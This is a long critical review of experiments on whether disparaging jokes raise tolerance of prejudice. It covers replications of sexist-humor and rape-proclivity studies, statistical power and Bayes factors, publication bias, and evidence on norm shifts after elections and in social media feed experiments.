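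Saucier and colleagues found that disparaging riddles could make participants express more prejudice. Participants often took confrontational riddles as disparaging too, and those riddles could then have the same effect. The researchers conclude only that racial humor may be able to strengthen norms against prejudice, and they warn that misunderstood jokes could reinforce prejudice instead.

But the misreading may not have caused the additional prejudice. Saucier and colleagues randomly assigned which type of riddle participants heard, but they could not assign how participants interpreted it. People who expect jokes about Black people to be insulting may already be more prejudiced, or live among people who tell such jokes, and they might have expressed more prejudice whatever riddle they heard. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same confrontational riddle and telling a random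 half whom it was meant to mock. If misreading increases prejudice, that half should express less of it.

Viewers can also misunderstand a subversive joke in the opposite direction and object to it as racist. In *Using humour to call out racism*, Assimakopoulos, Piata and Serafis (2025) discuss political satire that was meant to expose racism but offended people. They argue that a humorist's intent only partly determines how an audience perceives the joke. A viewer who mistakes antiracist satire for racism may be offended, while a prejudiced viewer who makes the same mistake may enjoy it, as some viewers of *All in the Family* enjoyed Archie Bunker. The mistake does different harm in each case, because the prejudiced viewer may conclude that the humorist shares his views, while the offended viewer gets no signal that prejudice is acceptable.

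Other people's reactions don't necessarily correct a viewer who misreads a joke. Laughter at a joke about a bigot sounds the same whether people are laughing at the bigot or at the group he insults, and a count of likes is just as ambiguous. In the second experiment by Thomas and colleagues, participants who were angry about the antigay meme were more likely to give it a thumbs-up when other viewers were angry too. The researchers suspect that these participants were endorsing the angry comments, but anyone who saw only the total would have counted them as fans of the joke. AI accounts also make likes easy to fake.

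A written comment can be clearer than laughter because it can state whom the joke mocks and whether the writer approves. None of these studies tested whether such a comment would stop a prejudiced viewer from taking a subversive joke as permission. Researchers could measure viewers' prejudice, show them the joke with ambiguous laughter, comments that mock the bigot, or no reactions, and then ask them to judge an act of discrimination. If the perceived norm drives the effect, comments that mock the bigot should reduce tolerance of discrimination most among prejudiced viewers, who would otherwise be most likely to think that everyone was laughing with them.

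## How well the findings hold up

Ford's group and others have repeatedly found the pattern that prejudiced norm theory predicts, but their studies usually differed in the jokes, the target or the outcome. A direct replication, which repeats an earlier study's procedure with new participants, is a stricter test. The best one in this field tested whether sexist jokes make hostile men more willing to commit rape, which is an extreme outcome.

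### Jokes and willingness to rape

Thomae and Viki (2013) reported three experiments with male students in Britain in *Why Did the Woman Cross the Road?*. In the second, 107 men from the universities of Kent and Cambridge filled in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory online and then read five jokes. Four of the jokes were sexist in one condition and one in the other. They then read five scenarios in which a man rapes a woman he knows. In one, a manager ignores a new employee's attempt to move away from him and tells her that being on good terms with her boss will help her career. The men rated, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), whether they would have behaved the same way. Researchers call the average rating self-reported rape proclivity.

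Average proclivity was 1.61 after the mostly sexist jokes and 1.35 after the mostly neutral ones. Men higher in hostile sexism reported more proclivity, and this link was stronger after the sexist jokes (a standardized slope of .51) than after the neutral ones (.31). The interaction was only just significant (p = .047). Both averages lie between "not at all" and "rather not", so a few men with higher answers could have strongly influenced the result.

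In *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity*, McLatchie and Thomae (2023) reported two preregistered replications of this experiment, with 530 men in all. Thomae had led the original study, so she knew the procedure and had good reason to hope that it would work again. The first replication used the original jokes, and the second used newer ones because the pretest of the originals was about 15 years old. Each replication had an 88 percent chance of detecting an interaction as large as the original one.

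The table shows the interaction coefficient (b) in each experiment. A positive b means that hostile sexism was more strongly associated with rape proclivity after sexist jokes, as the theory predicts.

| Experiment | Men | b | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 107 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| First replication | 268 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.22 to −0.02 |
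| Second replication | 262 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| All three | 637 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.05 |

The intervals here are b ± 1.96 standard errors. The original interval just excludes zero, but rounding makes zero appear to fall inside it. Some intervals in the 2023 paper don't match its coefficients. For example, it gives −0.22 to −0.02 for the second replication, which would make a clearly nonsignificant result significant. Those limits seem to belong to the first replication.

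McLatchie and Thomae coded the sexist condition as 1 and the control condition as −1, so b is half the difference between the two slopes. In the original study, each additional point of hostile sexism was associated with 0.26 points more proclivity after sexist jokes and 0.08 points more after neutral ones. The figures were 0.37 and 0.61 in the first replication, and 0.30 and 0.38 in the second. Men higher in hostile sexism reported more proclivity in every condition, but sexist jokes did not strengthen this association in either replication.

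The results for men high in hostile sexism are just as clear. The original study implied that sexist jokes raised their proclivity by about half a point. In the replications, it fell by 0.36 and 0.10 points, with 95 percent intervals of roughly −0.7 to 0 and −0.5 to 0.3. Both intervals exclude a half-point rise.

The pooled estimate doesn't show how much the three experiments' results differ, however. If all three had measured the same effect, the chance of differences this large would be less than 1%. The original result may have been a fluke, or the jokes may have had an effect on British students that they didn't have on the later participants.

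### What a Bayes factor measures

A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. McLatchie and Thomae used Bayes factors to tell these apart:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the effect exists ÷ probability of the data if it doesn't

A Bayes factor of 0.25 means that the data are four times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. Someone who had given the effect a 50 percent chance should then lower that to 20 percent. McLatchie and Thomae treat values between 0.33 and 3 as inconclusive. They treat values below 0.33 as moderate evidence against an effect and values below 0.10 as strong evidence against it. They treat values above 3 as moderate evidence for an effect and values above 10 as strong evidence for it.

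To calculate the top half of the ratio, researchers have to say how large they expect the effect to be. For each replication, McLatchie and Thomae assumed that b would be positive and that small values were more likely than large ones, and they used the original estimate, 0.09, to set the scale. The Bayes factors were 0.17 and 0.31, so both replications gave moderate evidence against the interaction. The original study's Bayes factor was 1.85, so its evidence was inconclusive even though its p-value was significant.

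When they pooled the three experiments, the Bayes factor was 0.04, which looks like much stronger evidence against an effect. But here they assumed an effect on the scale of 0.5, more than five times the original estimate. They changed the assumption because the original result can't fairly both set the expectation and count as evidence. Even so, a result near zero is very improbable if you expect an effect that large, so this choice favors the conclusion that there is no effect. With a scale of 0.09, the pooled Bayes factor would be about 0.25.

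A fairer calculation uses the original study only to set the expected size of the interaction, not as data. The two replications together then give a Bayes factor of roughly 0.12 to 0.15, depending on rounding. The new data are therefore about seven or eight times as probable if the interaction doesn't exist as if it is about as large as first reported. This is good evidence, but weaker than a Bayes factor of 0.04 would be.

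### Earlier studies that found an effect

The pooled analysis includes only one of the three experiments from 2013. In Thomae and Viki's first experiment, 96 students had an average proclivity score of 2.23 after sexist jokes and 1.65 after neutral ones (p = .003), but the researchers didn't measure hostile sexism. Their third experiment, with 218 students, is more relevant. They chose jokes without sexual content, in case that content had caused the earlier effect. These jokes didn't raise average proclivity, but the interaction with hostile sexism appeared again (p = .004).

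The difference between the student and online samples is the best evidence against dismissing the original result as a fluke. Converting the interactions from the second and third experiments and both replications into correlations, and weighting them by sample size, gives an average close to zero (about .01, 95 percent interval −.06 to .08). But the two British student samples each give a correlation of about .2, while the two later online samples give −.14 and −.05, so the average may not describe either population well.

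Viki, Thomae and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Sexist Humor and Type of Rape*, had 120 male students read sexist or neutral jokes and then a scenario in which a man rapes either an acquaintance or a stranger. The students who read sexist jokes and the acquaintance scenario reported the highest proclivity to rape (t = 3.89, p < .001). However, this result comes from comparing them with the other three groups combined, two of which had read the stranger scenario. Men report less proclivity in that scenario whatever jokes they have read, so the comparison mixes the effect of the jokes with the effect of the scenario.

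In Viki and colleagues' study, men who read about rape by an acquaintance had an average rape proclivity score of 2.45 after sexist jokes and 1.96 after neutral ones. If the groups were equal in size, the p-value for this difference is about .055, or about .12 using only the variation within these two groups. The evidence is weaker still for the prison sentences the men recommended. Viki and colleagues reported that sentences were shortest among men who read sexist jokes and then about rape by an acquaintance, but these averaged 5.93 years, compared with 6.21 after neutral jokes. The significant result came almost entirely from the much longer sentences that men recommended for rape by a stranger.

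Mónica Romero-Sánchez and her colleagues have published several supporting experiments. In 2010 they found that sexist jokes increased rape proclivity among male Spanish students, and that the men's hostile sexism made no significant difference to this effect. McLatchie and Thomae point out that the study could reliably detect only medium or large effects. The effect depended on how aversive the men found the jokes, but later papers differ on the direction. Thomae and Viki wrote that aversion increased proclivity. McLatchie and Thomae wrote that the jokes affected only men who did not find them aversive, and only this account fits prejudiced norm theory.

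Ford was a co-author of the group's 2017 study. According to XYonline's *Sexist humour and rape jokes*, sexist jokes told by a woman increased rape proclivity among men high in hostile sexism. The increase was larger than when a man told the jokes for moderately violent scenarios, but the teller's sex made no difference for highly violent ones. *Sexist Humor and Sexual Aggression Against Women* (2021) reports two further experiments, with 108 and 132 participants. In the first, researchers prompted some men to think about acting under outside pressure. Among these men, those high in hostile sexism reported greater proclivity after sexist humor. The second experiment, which measured how readily aggressive sexual thoughts came to mind, only partly replicated this.

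These studies found that sexist jokes can have an effect, but under different conditions. The effect depended on the victim's relationship to the rapist in one study, and on aversion, hostile sexism, the teller's sex or a feeling of outside pressure in others. Some of these conditions follow from the theory, and Viki and colleagues say they predicted theirs. But the more conditions researchers can examine, the more likely they are to find a significant result by chance, and without preregistration readers can't tell which conditions were chosen beforehand.

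### Objections to the replications

McLatchie and Thomae recruited their participants through Mechanical Turk and included no attention checks. A man who picks answers near the middle of every scale will report moderate proclivity whatever jokes he has seen, which would hide a real effect. The results show signs of this. Average proclivity was above 2 in both replications, and benevolent sexism predicted it three or four times as strongly as in the original study. We would expect such a link if some men gave high answers to everything and others gave low ones.

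The researchers checked attention indirectly, using the jokes they had invited participants to add. Removing the 29 men in the first replication and 17 in the second who had written something irrelevant, such as copied prose, hardly changed the results. But about three quarters of the men contributed no joke, so the researchers couldn't check their attention this way.

The control jokes pose a more serious problem. In the original study, participants rated the sexist jokes 6.40 and the control jokes 1.39 for sexism on a nine-point scale. The replications used a seven-point scale, on which that gap would be about 3.8 points, but their gaps were only 1.4 and 0.7. Participants in the first replication saw the same jokes as the original students but rated the control jokes near the middle of the scale. In the second, the newer control jokes included a crude one about gynecologists, which some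 men may reasonably have considered sexist.

If the two conditions differed less in sexism, the jokes should also have had less effect. McLatchie and Thomae acknowledge this possibility, and none of their further analyses rules it out. As a rough guide, if the effect shrinks in proportion to the gap in sexism ratings, the original b of 0.09 would fall to about 0.03 in the first replication and 0.02 in the second. The replications' combined estimate was −0.08 (interval −0.16 to 0.00), so even these smaller effects fit the data poorly. But the effect may not shrink proportionally, and the experiments were too small to detect effects of that size.

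The participants also differed from the original students in nationality. Most were American, a sizable minority were Indian, and none were British. Excluding men whose first language was not English barely changed the main results, although the second replication's Bayes factor rose from 0.31 to 0.39, just inside the inconclusive range. The pooled evidence still favored no interaction.

The men were also older, averaging 34 and 37 instead of 22. McLatchie and Thomae found similar results after controlling for age. This accounts for any tendency of older men to report more or less proclivity in general, but it doesn't test whether sexist jokes affect younger men differently, which would require comparing the interaction between younger and older participants.

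No reanalysis can answer the objection that rape is far removed from everyday tolerance of discrimination. Someone who hears a joke about women washing dishes could infer that colleagues would accept a patronizing remark without inferring that they would accept rape. McLatchie and Thomae say that their results don't necessarily mean that the processes in prejudiced norm theory are wrong. That is fair, but Thomae and Viki had presented the original result as support for the theory and as a reason to extend it to violence, so the failure to repeat that result should count somewhat against the theory.

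### How many people an experiment needs

Most experiments on disparagement humor are too small to estimate an interaction precisely. Suppose half of N people read disparaging jokes and the other half read neutral ones, and prejudice and tolerance both have a standard deviation of 1. If prejudice explains little of the variation in tolerance, the slope of tolerance on prejudice has a standard error of about 1/√(N/2) in each half. The interaction is the difference between the two slopes, and its standard error is about 2/√N.

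For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the .05 level, the true difference, d, has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 allow for bad luck. Setting d equal to 2.8 × 2/√N gives:

N = (5.6/d)²

| True difference between the slopes | People needed in the two conditions |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 100 |
| 0.28 | 400 |
| 0.20 | 784 |
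| 0.10 | 3,136 |

In the 2014 experiment on a Muslim employee, the slopes after anti-Muslim and neutral jokes differed by 0.56, but those two conditions included only about 67 people. Even if the true difference was that large, the experiment had only about a 63 percent chance of detecting it. The newsroom experiment had about 53 men in its two joke conditions, which gave it about a 56 percent chance of detecting the difference it reported.

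Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If the true difference for the Muslim employee was 0.28, an experiment of that size would produce a significant result only about one time in five, and only if it overestimated the difference by at least 70 percent. When journals mostly publish significant results, readers see the overestimates. McLatchie and Thomae call this the winner's curse and suggest it as one explanation for the original finding.

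If a study's p-value is near .05, a replication of the same size has only about a 50 percent chance of reaching significance, even if the original estimate is exactly right. To get an 80 percent chance, researchers need about twice as many people. For Thomae and Viki's second experiment, that means about 212 men, close to the minimum of 215 that McLatchie and Thomae calculated by another method.

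### Results that just reach significance

If an experiment has 80 percent power, about three quarters of its significant results should have p-values below .01, and only about 3 percent should fall between .04 and .05. A result in that range is still nearly three times as likely as it would be with no effect. McLatchie and Thomae write that such p-values are more likely without a real effect, but this is true only when power is above about 95 percent.

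Several important results in this field are close to the threshold for statistical significance. The p-value was .047 in Thomae and Viki's second experiment and .05 for the comparison between the gay and "racist" student associations, and the link between mindset and norm in Ford and Ferguson's sequence fell just short of significance. Other results are much clearer, such as the interaction for Muslim prisoners, which had a t-value of 3.18 (a p-value of about .002).

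### One research group and many imagined decisions

Ford designed or co-wrote most of the central experiments, including those from 2000, 2001, 2008, 2013 and 2014. He also co-wrote the Chilean paper *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* and the Spanish study on women who tell sexist jokes. When he told readers of The Conversation that a variety of experiments supported the theory, he was referring to his own and his colleagues' work.

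This is common when one person develops a theory, and it doesn't suggest wrongdoing. But researchers who work together often share jokes, questionnaires and methods of analysis, so a mistake in one of these can affect many results. Bingbing Zhang's meme study is valuable partly because she worked outside the group and also found a stronger effect on people with negative attitudes toward the target.

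Many of the outcomes are also imagined. Participants pictured themselves belittling an employee or running a prison and said how they would feel or what they would do. UPI (2007) reported that jokes about blondes and women drivers are not harmless because exposure to sexist humor can lead to discrimination, but the donations in the experiment it described, which Ford's group published in 2008, were imagined. A man who says he would donate little in an imaginary office might still give generously when a colleague asks him in person, or the reverse.

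The two budget experiments provide better evidence about behavior. Participants were still dividing someone else's money in a laboratory task, but those in the later experiment had some reason to think their choices would cost a real student group money.

### Results that may be missing

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Two theses that Ford supervised show how it could unbalance a literature. Triplett's positive result for antigay jokes became part of the 2014 article by Ford and his colleagues. Richardson tested whether sexist comedy makes hostile men less willing to follow women's judgments, and found no effect.

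Richardson showed 81 male students sexist or neutral comedy clips, then had them judge the lengths of lines in a virtual room. Three other avatars, all women or all men, sometimes gave the same wrong answer. He expected men high in hostile sexism to go along with the women's wrong answers less often after the sexist clips, but the interaction was not significant (p = .391).

This null result is weak evidence, though. Richardson excluded 30 students who suspected the purpose of the study because they had conformed much less often than the others. Nineteen of them had watched the sexist clips, so excluding them could have created differences between the groups that random assignment was supposed to prevent. Another weakness is that the study measured conformity, and a man might conform to women even if he doesn't care how they are treated.

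*Weaponized Meta-Memetics* (Koutonias, 2020), another thesis with a null result, tested whether racist memes make a racist argument seem more acceptable. Participants read a passage opposing racial mixing after seeing offensive memes, before seeing them, or without seeing any. The groups, of 29 to 36 people, did not differ significantly in how credible (p = .373) or harmful (p = .462) they found the passage. But about 42 percent of respondents said they didn't understand one of the memes. Koutonias also measured participants' familiarity with memes, not their prejudice, so he could not test whether the memes' effect depends on prejudice, which is the interaction that matters most here.

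Publication bias alone probably did not produce the whole literature. If there were no real effect, only about one experiment in 40 should give a significant result in the predicted direction, so researchers would have had to leave a very large number of failed experiments unpublished. But they can get false positives much more often if they choose among several outcomes, subgroups or exclusion rules after seeing the data. Together, selective publication and flexible analysis could have made a modest effect look large.

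### Reviews and replications of the other experiments

There appears to be no meta-analysis of disparagement humor and tolerance of discrimination. A meta-analysis could combine the results of many studies to estimate the average effect and look for signs of missing results. It is unclear whether anyone has run a preregistered direct replication of Ford's experiments from 2000, 2001, 2008 or 2014. The replications by McLatchie and Thomae concern a different outcome, and *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy*, a preregistered experiment by Weber and colleagues, did not test the interaction.

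*The Effects of Humor in the Media*, a review by Nathan Miczo and Danyang Zhao, doesn't fill this gap. The first version, from March 2026, covers 34 experiments, of which seven used disparaging humor and two drew on prejudiced norm theory. The journal version, published in August, covers 47 articles and lists only one as using the theory. The reviewers searched for "humor" and "media effects" in work from 2008 onward, so they would have missed Ford's early experiments and many in which people simply read jokes. The low count therefore doesn't mean that hardly anyone has tested the theory.

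Miczo and Zhao also decided not to summarize the experiments' results, so we can't learn from their review how often the results supported the theory. Their review does show that 35 of the 47 articles measured how funny or amusing people found the material, while only three measured whether people agreed with it. Most of these experiments therefore can't distinguish playful laughter from agreement with the joke.

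### Grading the four outcomes

There is moderate evidence that hearing a few disparaging jokes does not make listeners much more prejudiced. Several experiments on different groups found no lasting pattern of change, and the largest contrary result came from a laboratory that had also reported a null result. A small effect remains possible, especially among people who were already prejudiced.

The evidence that disparaging jokes change the perceived norm is weak to moderate. Ford's group found the predicted pattern in 2001 and 2008, but the direct test for Muslims in 2014 was not statistically significant. Researchers have also relied heavily on mediation analysis, which can't establish that the perceived norm causes people's responses.

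Greater tolerance of discrimination is the best supported of the outcomes the theory predicts, with moderate evidence. In several experiments, prejudiced participants became more tolerant of discrimination after disparaging jokes, including some experiments where serious insults did not have this effect. The true effect is probably smaller than the published estimates. A preregistered repeat of the supervisor experiment with 400 people in the two joke conditions would have a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one reported for the Muslim employee.

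The evidence that disparagement humor increases discrimination itself is weak. The budget experiments make it plausible that jokes can influence small decisions about money, but there are only a few experiments, all from one research group. The replications suggest that a few sexist jokes do not increase even the stated willingness of hostile men to commit sexual violence, at least among men like those McLatchie and Thomae recruited.

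## Whether the effect lasts and adds up

Nearly all the experiments measured people's responses within minutes of a handful of jokes. A man who excuses a supervisor's sexist remark just after reading sexist jokes may return to his usual standard later that day, which would be consistent with prejudiced norm theory. In his essay for The Conversation, Ford writes that the jokes affect people's understanding of norms "in the immediate context". Once people leave that context, they have other signals about what is acceptable.

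A man who hears sexist jokes at lunch with colleagues could conclude that those colleagues don't mind sexism, which is a norm for one situation. Or he could conclude that people in general mind it less than he had thought, and apply that norm with his family, at his next job and online. Even the first conclusion may last for years, because he can remember who laughed. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to question the same man some time later, once among those colleagues and once somewhere else. No experiment on disparagement humor appears to have done this.

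### Three predictions about repeated jokes

One prediction is that the effects accumulate. *Hate Speech Epidemic* (2020), by Michał Bilewicz and Wiktor Soral, argues that this happens with hate speech. It argues that people who often encounter hate speech come to see insulting a group as normal, which erodes the norms against discrimination. They also come to feel contempt instead of empathy and become less able to recognize that the language is offensive.

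Accumulation depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose each day's jokes raise a listener's tolerance of discrimination by e, and a fraction r of the effect remains the next day. With daily exposure, the total rises toward:

e / (1 − r)

If someone sees such jokes every day and half the effect remains from one day to the next, the total never exceeds twice the effect of one day's jokes. If 80 percent remains, the total approaches five times that effect. At that rate, though, only about a fifth of the effect of a single exposure would be left a week later (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), and a small study would probably miss it. So an effect that seems to vanish within a week could still build up with daily exposure.

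A second prediction is that the effect levels off, because once a listener has learned that his colleagues tolerate sexism, he learns little from another joke. Suppose a new employee starts out as if he had observed ten people, two of them tolerant of sexism, and counts each new colleague who laughs at a sexist joke as one more tolerant person. After ten colleagues have laughed, he thinks 60 percent of people are tolerant (12 of 20). His estimate rises to 73 percent after 20 and 84 percent after 40. The first ten raised it by 40 points, and the last 20 by only 11. If one colleague had told all the jokes and nobody else had reacted, the employee would have learned mainly about that colleague.

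The third prediction is that repeated jokes will bore audiences or provoke a backlash. *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* describes a theory of persuasion in which repeating a message at first helps people take in its arguments, but later makes them bored or resistant. Prejudiced norm theory also supports this prediction, because listeners who no longer find the jokes funny may stop going along with them. Listeners who dislike the jokes might also become more determined to oppose them.

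All three could be true of the same person, whose tolerance might rise over the first few jokes, level off and then fall. An experiment that compared only two doses could then find an increase, a decrease or no difference, depending on which two the researchers chose.

### Jokes about politicians, a week later

Few experiments have included a follow-up. Andrés Mendiburo-Seguel and two colleagues ran two that did, both measuring Chilean students' trust in politicians on a 100-point scale.

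In the first study, students watched about 13 minutes of video. One group saw a comedian mocking politicians, another saw the same comedian mocking ordinary people, and the third saw a journalist criticizing politicians without humor. In the second, students received political cartoons, non-political cartoons or political headlines on WhatsApp twice a day for a week.

| Average trust in politicians | Before | After the material | A week later |
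|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: comedy about politicians | 30.2 | 23.6 | 29.1 |
| First experiment: comedy about ordinary people | 28.8 | 30.8 | 28.8 |
| First experiment: serious criticism of politicians | 30.2 | 23.3 | 28.6 |
| Second experiment: political cartoons | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| Second experiment: non-political cartoons | 27.3 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Second experiment: political headlines | 26.4 | 27.4 | 28.0 |

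In the first experiment, trust fell by about seven points after the comedy about politicians, then recovered almost completely. It fell just as much after the serious criticism, so the humor itself made no visible difference. The changes over time differed significantly between the groups (p < .01), but the direct comparisons right after the videos were not significant. The researchers analyzed data from 94 students after excluding about 60 for not watching the video properly or not following instructions.

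Mendiburo-Seguel and colleagues had expected the effect to be short-lived because they thought people would give the comedy little thought. But students who watched the political comedy reported reflecting on it about as much (69 out of 100) as those who watched the serious criticism (63), and more than those who watched the other comedy (46). This result doesn't fit well with the idea that humor in general stops people from thinking carefully, though reflecting on a joke isn't the same as criticizing it.

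A week of political cartoons had no significant effect. If students' answers were about as stable as in the first experiment, the 95 percent interval for the cartoons' effect, compared with non-political ones, runs from roughly −6 to +4 points. This excludes a drop of nearly nine points, the size of the drop the political comedy produced relative to the other comedy, but not a drop half that size. The result is evidence against a large cumulative effect, but a cartoon takes seconds to read, so 14 of them may be a weaker treatment than one long comedy routine. Also, only 146 of the 347 students who began the experiment answered all three questionnaires.

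Findings about politicians also may not apply to women, Muslims or gay people. Santiago residents considered prejudice against politicians completely acceptable, so jokes had no restraint to remove. Their trust in politicians was already low, so it had little room to fall. The comedian also mocked named politicians over real bribery scandals, and hearing about a bribe can reasonably lower a viewer's trust. The effects of jokes about a disputed group might fade faster or more slowly, and these experiments give little reason to expect one over the other.

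### Getting used to it

There is better evidence that repetition can change moral judgments outside the laboratory. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent 607 Americans text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated these acts less unethical than wrongdoing they hadn't read about, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient.

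This supports the idea that the effect accumulates, but the leniency applied to acts that participants had read about repeatedly. They judged new wrongdoing more harshly than those acts, so the leniency did not fully extend to other acts. It would have to extend further for disparaging jokes to have the effect in question, since reading many jokes about women would have to make a man more lenient toward a supervisor's behavior that he has never encountered.

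Researchers who study hate speech have proposed that such spread occurs. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two nationwide surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. In the first survey, Polish adults said how often they encountered hate speech against Muslims or gay people, then rated how offensive they found six derogatory statements. Those who encountered hate speech often were less sensitive to it, which statistically accounted for part of the link between exposure and prejudice. Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* describes the researchers' idea of a tipping point, after which hateful messages no longer provoke a strong emotional response and seem less harmful and less contrary to social norms.

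Unlike the process in prejudiced norm theory, desensitization doesn't depend on what a person thinks others approve of. A desensitized person no longer feels that an insult is serious, so he would carry the change into other settings. The change could also affect people who weren't already prejudiced. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* (2023) reports an experiment in which people exposed to hate speech became less able to take the perspective of others, whatever group those others belonged to.

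However, the surveys can't show that exposure causes prejudice. Prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common, and find it less offensive because they agree with it. A later survey has a similar weakness. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, asked 1,060 Polish adults where they got their news and, six months later, asked 628 people how normal anti-Muslim hate speech was. Compared with people who relied on traditional media, frequent social media users considered it more normal and were more prejudiced against Muslims. But because the researchers asked how normal it was only in the second wave, they couldn't tell whether the two groups' views had diverged over the six months or had differed all along.

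*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 55 studies, including 22 randomized experiments and 25 correlational studies. Exposure to hateful content was associated with attitudes toward the target that were about 0.41 standard deviations more negative, but the effect varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to what a new study would find. The meta-analysis found no significant effect on stereotypes.

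These findings may not apply to jokes. In Ford's experiments, serious insults did not make sexist people more tolerant of sexism, perhaps because open hostility reminded them that sexism is wrong. If repeated exposure weakens that reaction, insults might eventually have the effect that jokes have immediately. But jokes provoke less alarm to begin with, so there may be less of a reaction for repetition to weaken.

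### Norms that moved after two elections

Two studies of US presidential elections suggest that the norms people carry from place to place can change, though neither study involved jokes.

Christian Crandall, Jason Miller and Mark White (2018) surveyed supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton before and after the 2016 election. According to Pacific Standard's *Trump's Election Made Bigotry More Acceptable*, both sides thought prejudice against the groups Trump had targeted was more acceptable after he won. Their views on prejudice against groups that had played no part in the campaign changed little, so a general shift in how people answered probably doesn't explain the result.

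But participants also reported being less prejudiced themselves toward the targeted groups after the election. Crandall and his colleagues suggest that people judge how prejudiced they are by comparing themselves with others. Someone who discovers that the country is more prejudiced than he thought may decide that he is fairly tolerant.

*Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, published by Arnold, Wong Chavez and colleagues in January 2026, reports a similar study of students at a midwestern university. Crandall was again one of the researchers. They surveyed 362 students in September and October 2024 and a separate 261 in mid-November. Each student rated how acceptable it was to feel negatively about 60 of 128 social groups, and how they themselves felt about those groups. In December, another 188 people rated how negatively Trump had spoken about each group during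 the campaign.

The ratings were mostly stable. Arnold and colleagues found that where they changed, the more negatively Trump had spoken about a group, the more the perceived acceptability of prejudice against it rose, as in 2016. This time, students' own reported prejudice against those groups rose too. Dolan (2026), in *Donald Trump’s 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice*, suggests that the 2024 result surprised people less and so did less to change the standard they judged themselves by. This explanation may be right, but it was proposed after the findings were known.

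After 2016, the researchers wrote in Undark that Trump's election "did not create new prejudices" but made existing ones more acceptable. After 2024, however, Crandall told Dolan that Trump can create strong new prejudices, especially against groups people have little opinion about. If he is right, jokes about an unfamiliar group might create prejudice even if jokes about women do not. Experiments on listeners have mostly used jokes about familiar groups, so they provide little evidence about this.

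Neither possibility is easy to test by sampling different students before and after. Arnold and colleagues compared averages for each social group, so they couldn't see whether any individual changed, or whether those who were already prejudiced changed most. Their students were mostly White women, and the study covered a few weeks, so it doesn't show how the rest of the country responded or how long the changes lasted. Other events in those weeks could also have affected the ratings.

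Results can depend on the choice of sample. *Changes in Americans' prejudices during the presidency of Donald Trump* (2022) combined 13 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Racial and religious prejudice rose among Trump's supporters and fell among his opponents, and changing norms appeared to explain both. Ford's experiments found a similar interaction, in which the same message moved two audiences in opposite directions. In the 2024 student study, by contrast, the change was about the same among students who leaned Democratic and Republican.

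The political scientist Daniel Hopkins and a colleague used a survey that questioned the same people in 13 waves between 2008 and 2018. Their abstract, reprinted by MindBlog (2019), reports that White Americans expressed less prejudice against Black and Hispanic people after the 2016 campaign by most measures, and that the data rule out even a small average increase. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), prejudice declined in both parties but more among Democrats. Hopkins points to an old finding in political science that the public moves in the opposite direction from the president. The survey results are the clearest evidence for backlash, although Hopkins also thinks Trump may have encouraged a small number of highly prejudiced people.

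An election is also a much stronger signal than a joke, because it shows people how tens of millions of others voted rather than, at most, how a few reacted. These studies make it plausible that norms about prejudice can shift across a country within weeks, but they don't show that jokes could cause such a shift.

### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers can now test the effects of longer exposure by changing what people see on social media. Several of the main experiments changed how much hostile content people saw, but none tested disparagement humor separately.

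Experiments are valuable partly because correlations can mislead. *Can intergroup contact on social media improve intergroup relations?* (2025) found that people who had more contact with another racial group on social media were less prejudiced, both at one point in time and over time. But an experiment that changed the racial makeup of the accounts in participants' real Twitter feeds found no causal effect on attitudes or behavior. The surveys linking hate speech to prejudice could mislead in the same way.

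Hostile posts had a small but detectable effect in a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Americans. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved such posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants then rated how warmly they felt toward the other party, from 0 to 100:

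| Change in the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The experiment can't distinguish a ceiling, where the first additional posts matter most, from steady accumulation. The two effects were about equal although one change in exposure was four times as large as the other, which might suggest a ceiling. But if the effect were proportional to exposure, a 23 percent increase would lower warmth by about 0.5 points, which is within the interval for that group.

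Piccardi and colleagues also found that participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad while using X, and those who saw more felt angrier and sadder. Neither difference was significant in the survey a day after the experiment ended, but the change in warmth was still detectable. Feelings toward a group may therefore outlast the mood a post creates, at least briefly.

If such effects kept adding up, months of treatment should produce much larger ones. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking methods on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Most of the methods promoted posts that might reduce hostility between the parties. On average, the methods reduced an index of political hostility by only 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward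 their own party and the other by about 1.5 points. They had no effect on empathy for the other side.

The longer experiment had no larger effect than the ten-day one. This is only weak evidence against steady accumulation, because the two experiments changed feeds in different ways. Stray and colleagues' extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones. Dislike of the other party is a prejudice that many Americans express freely, so parties are another doubtful stand-in for a disputed group.

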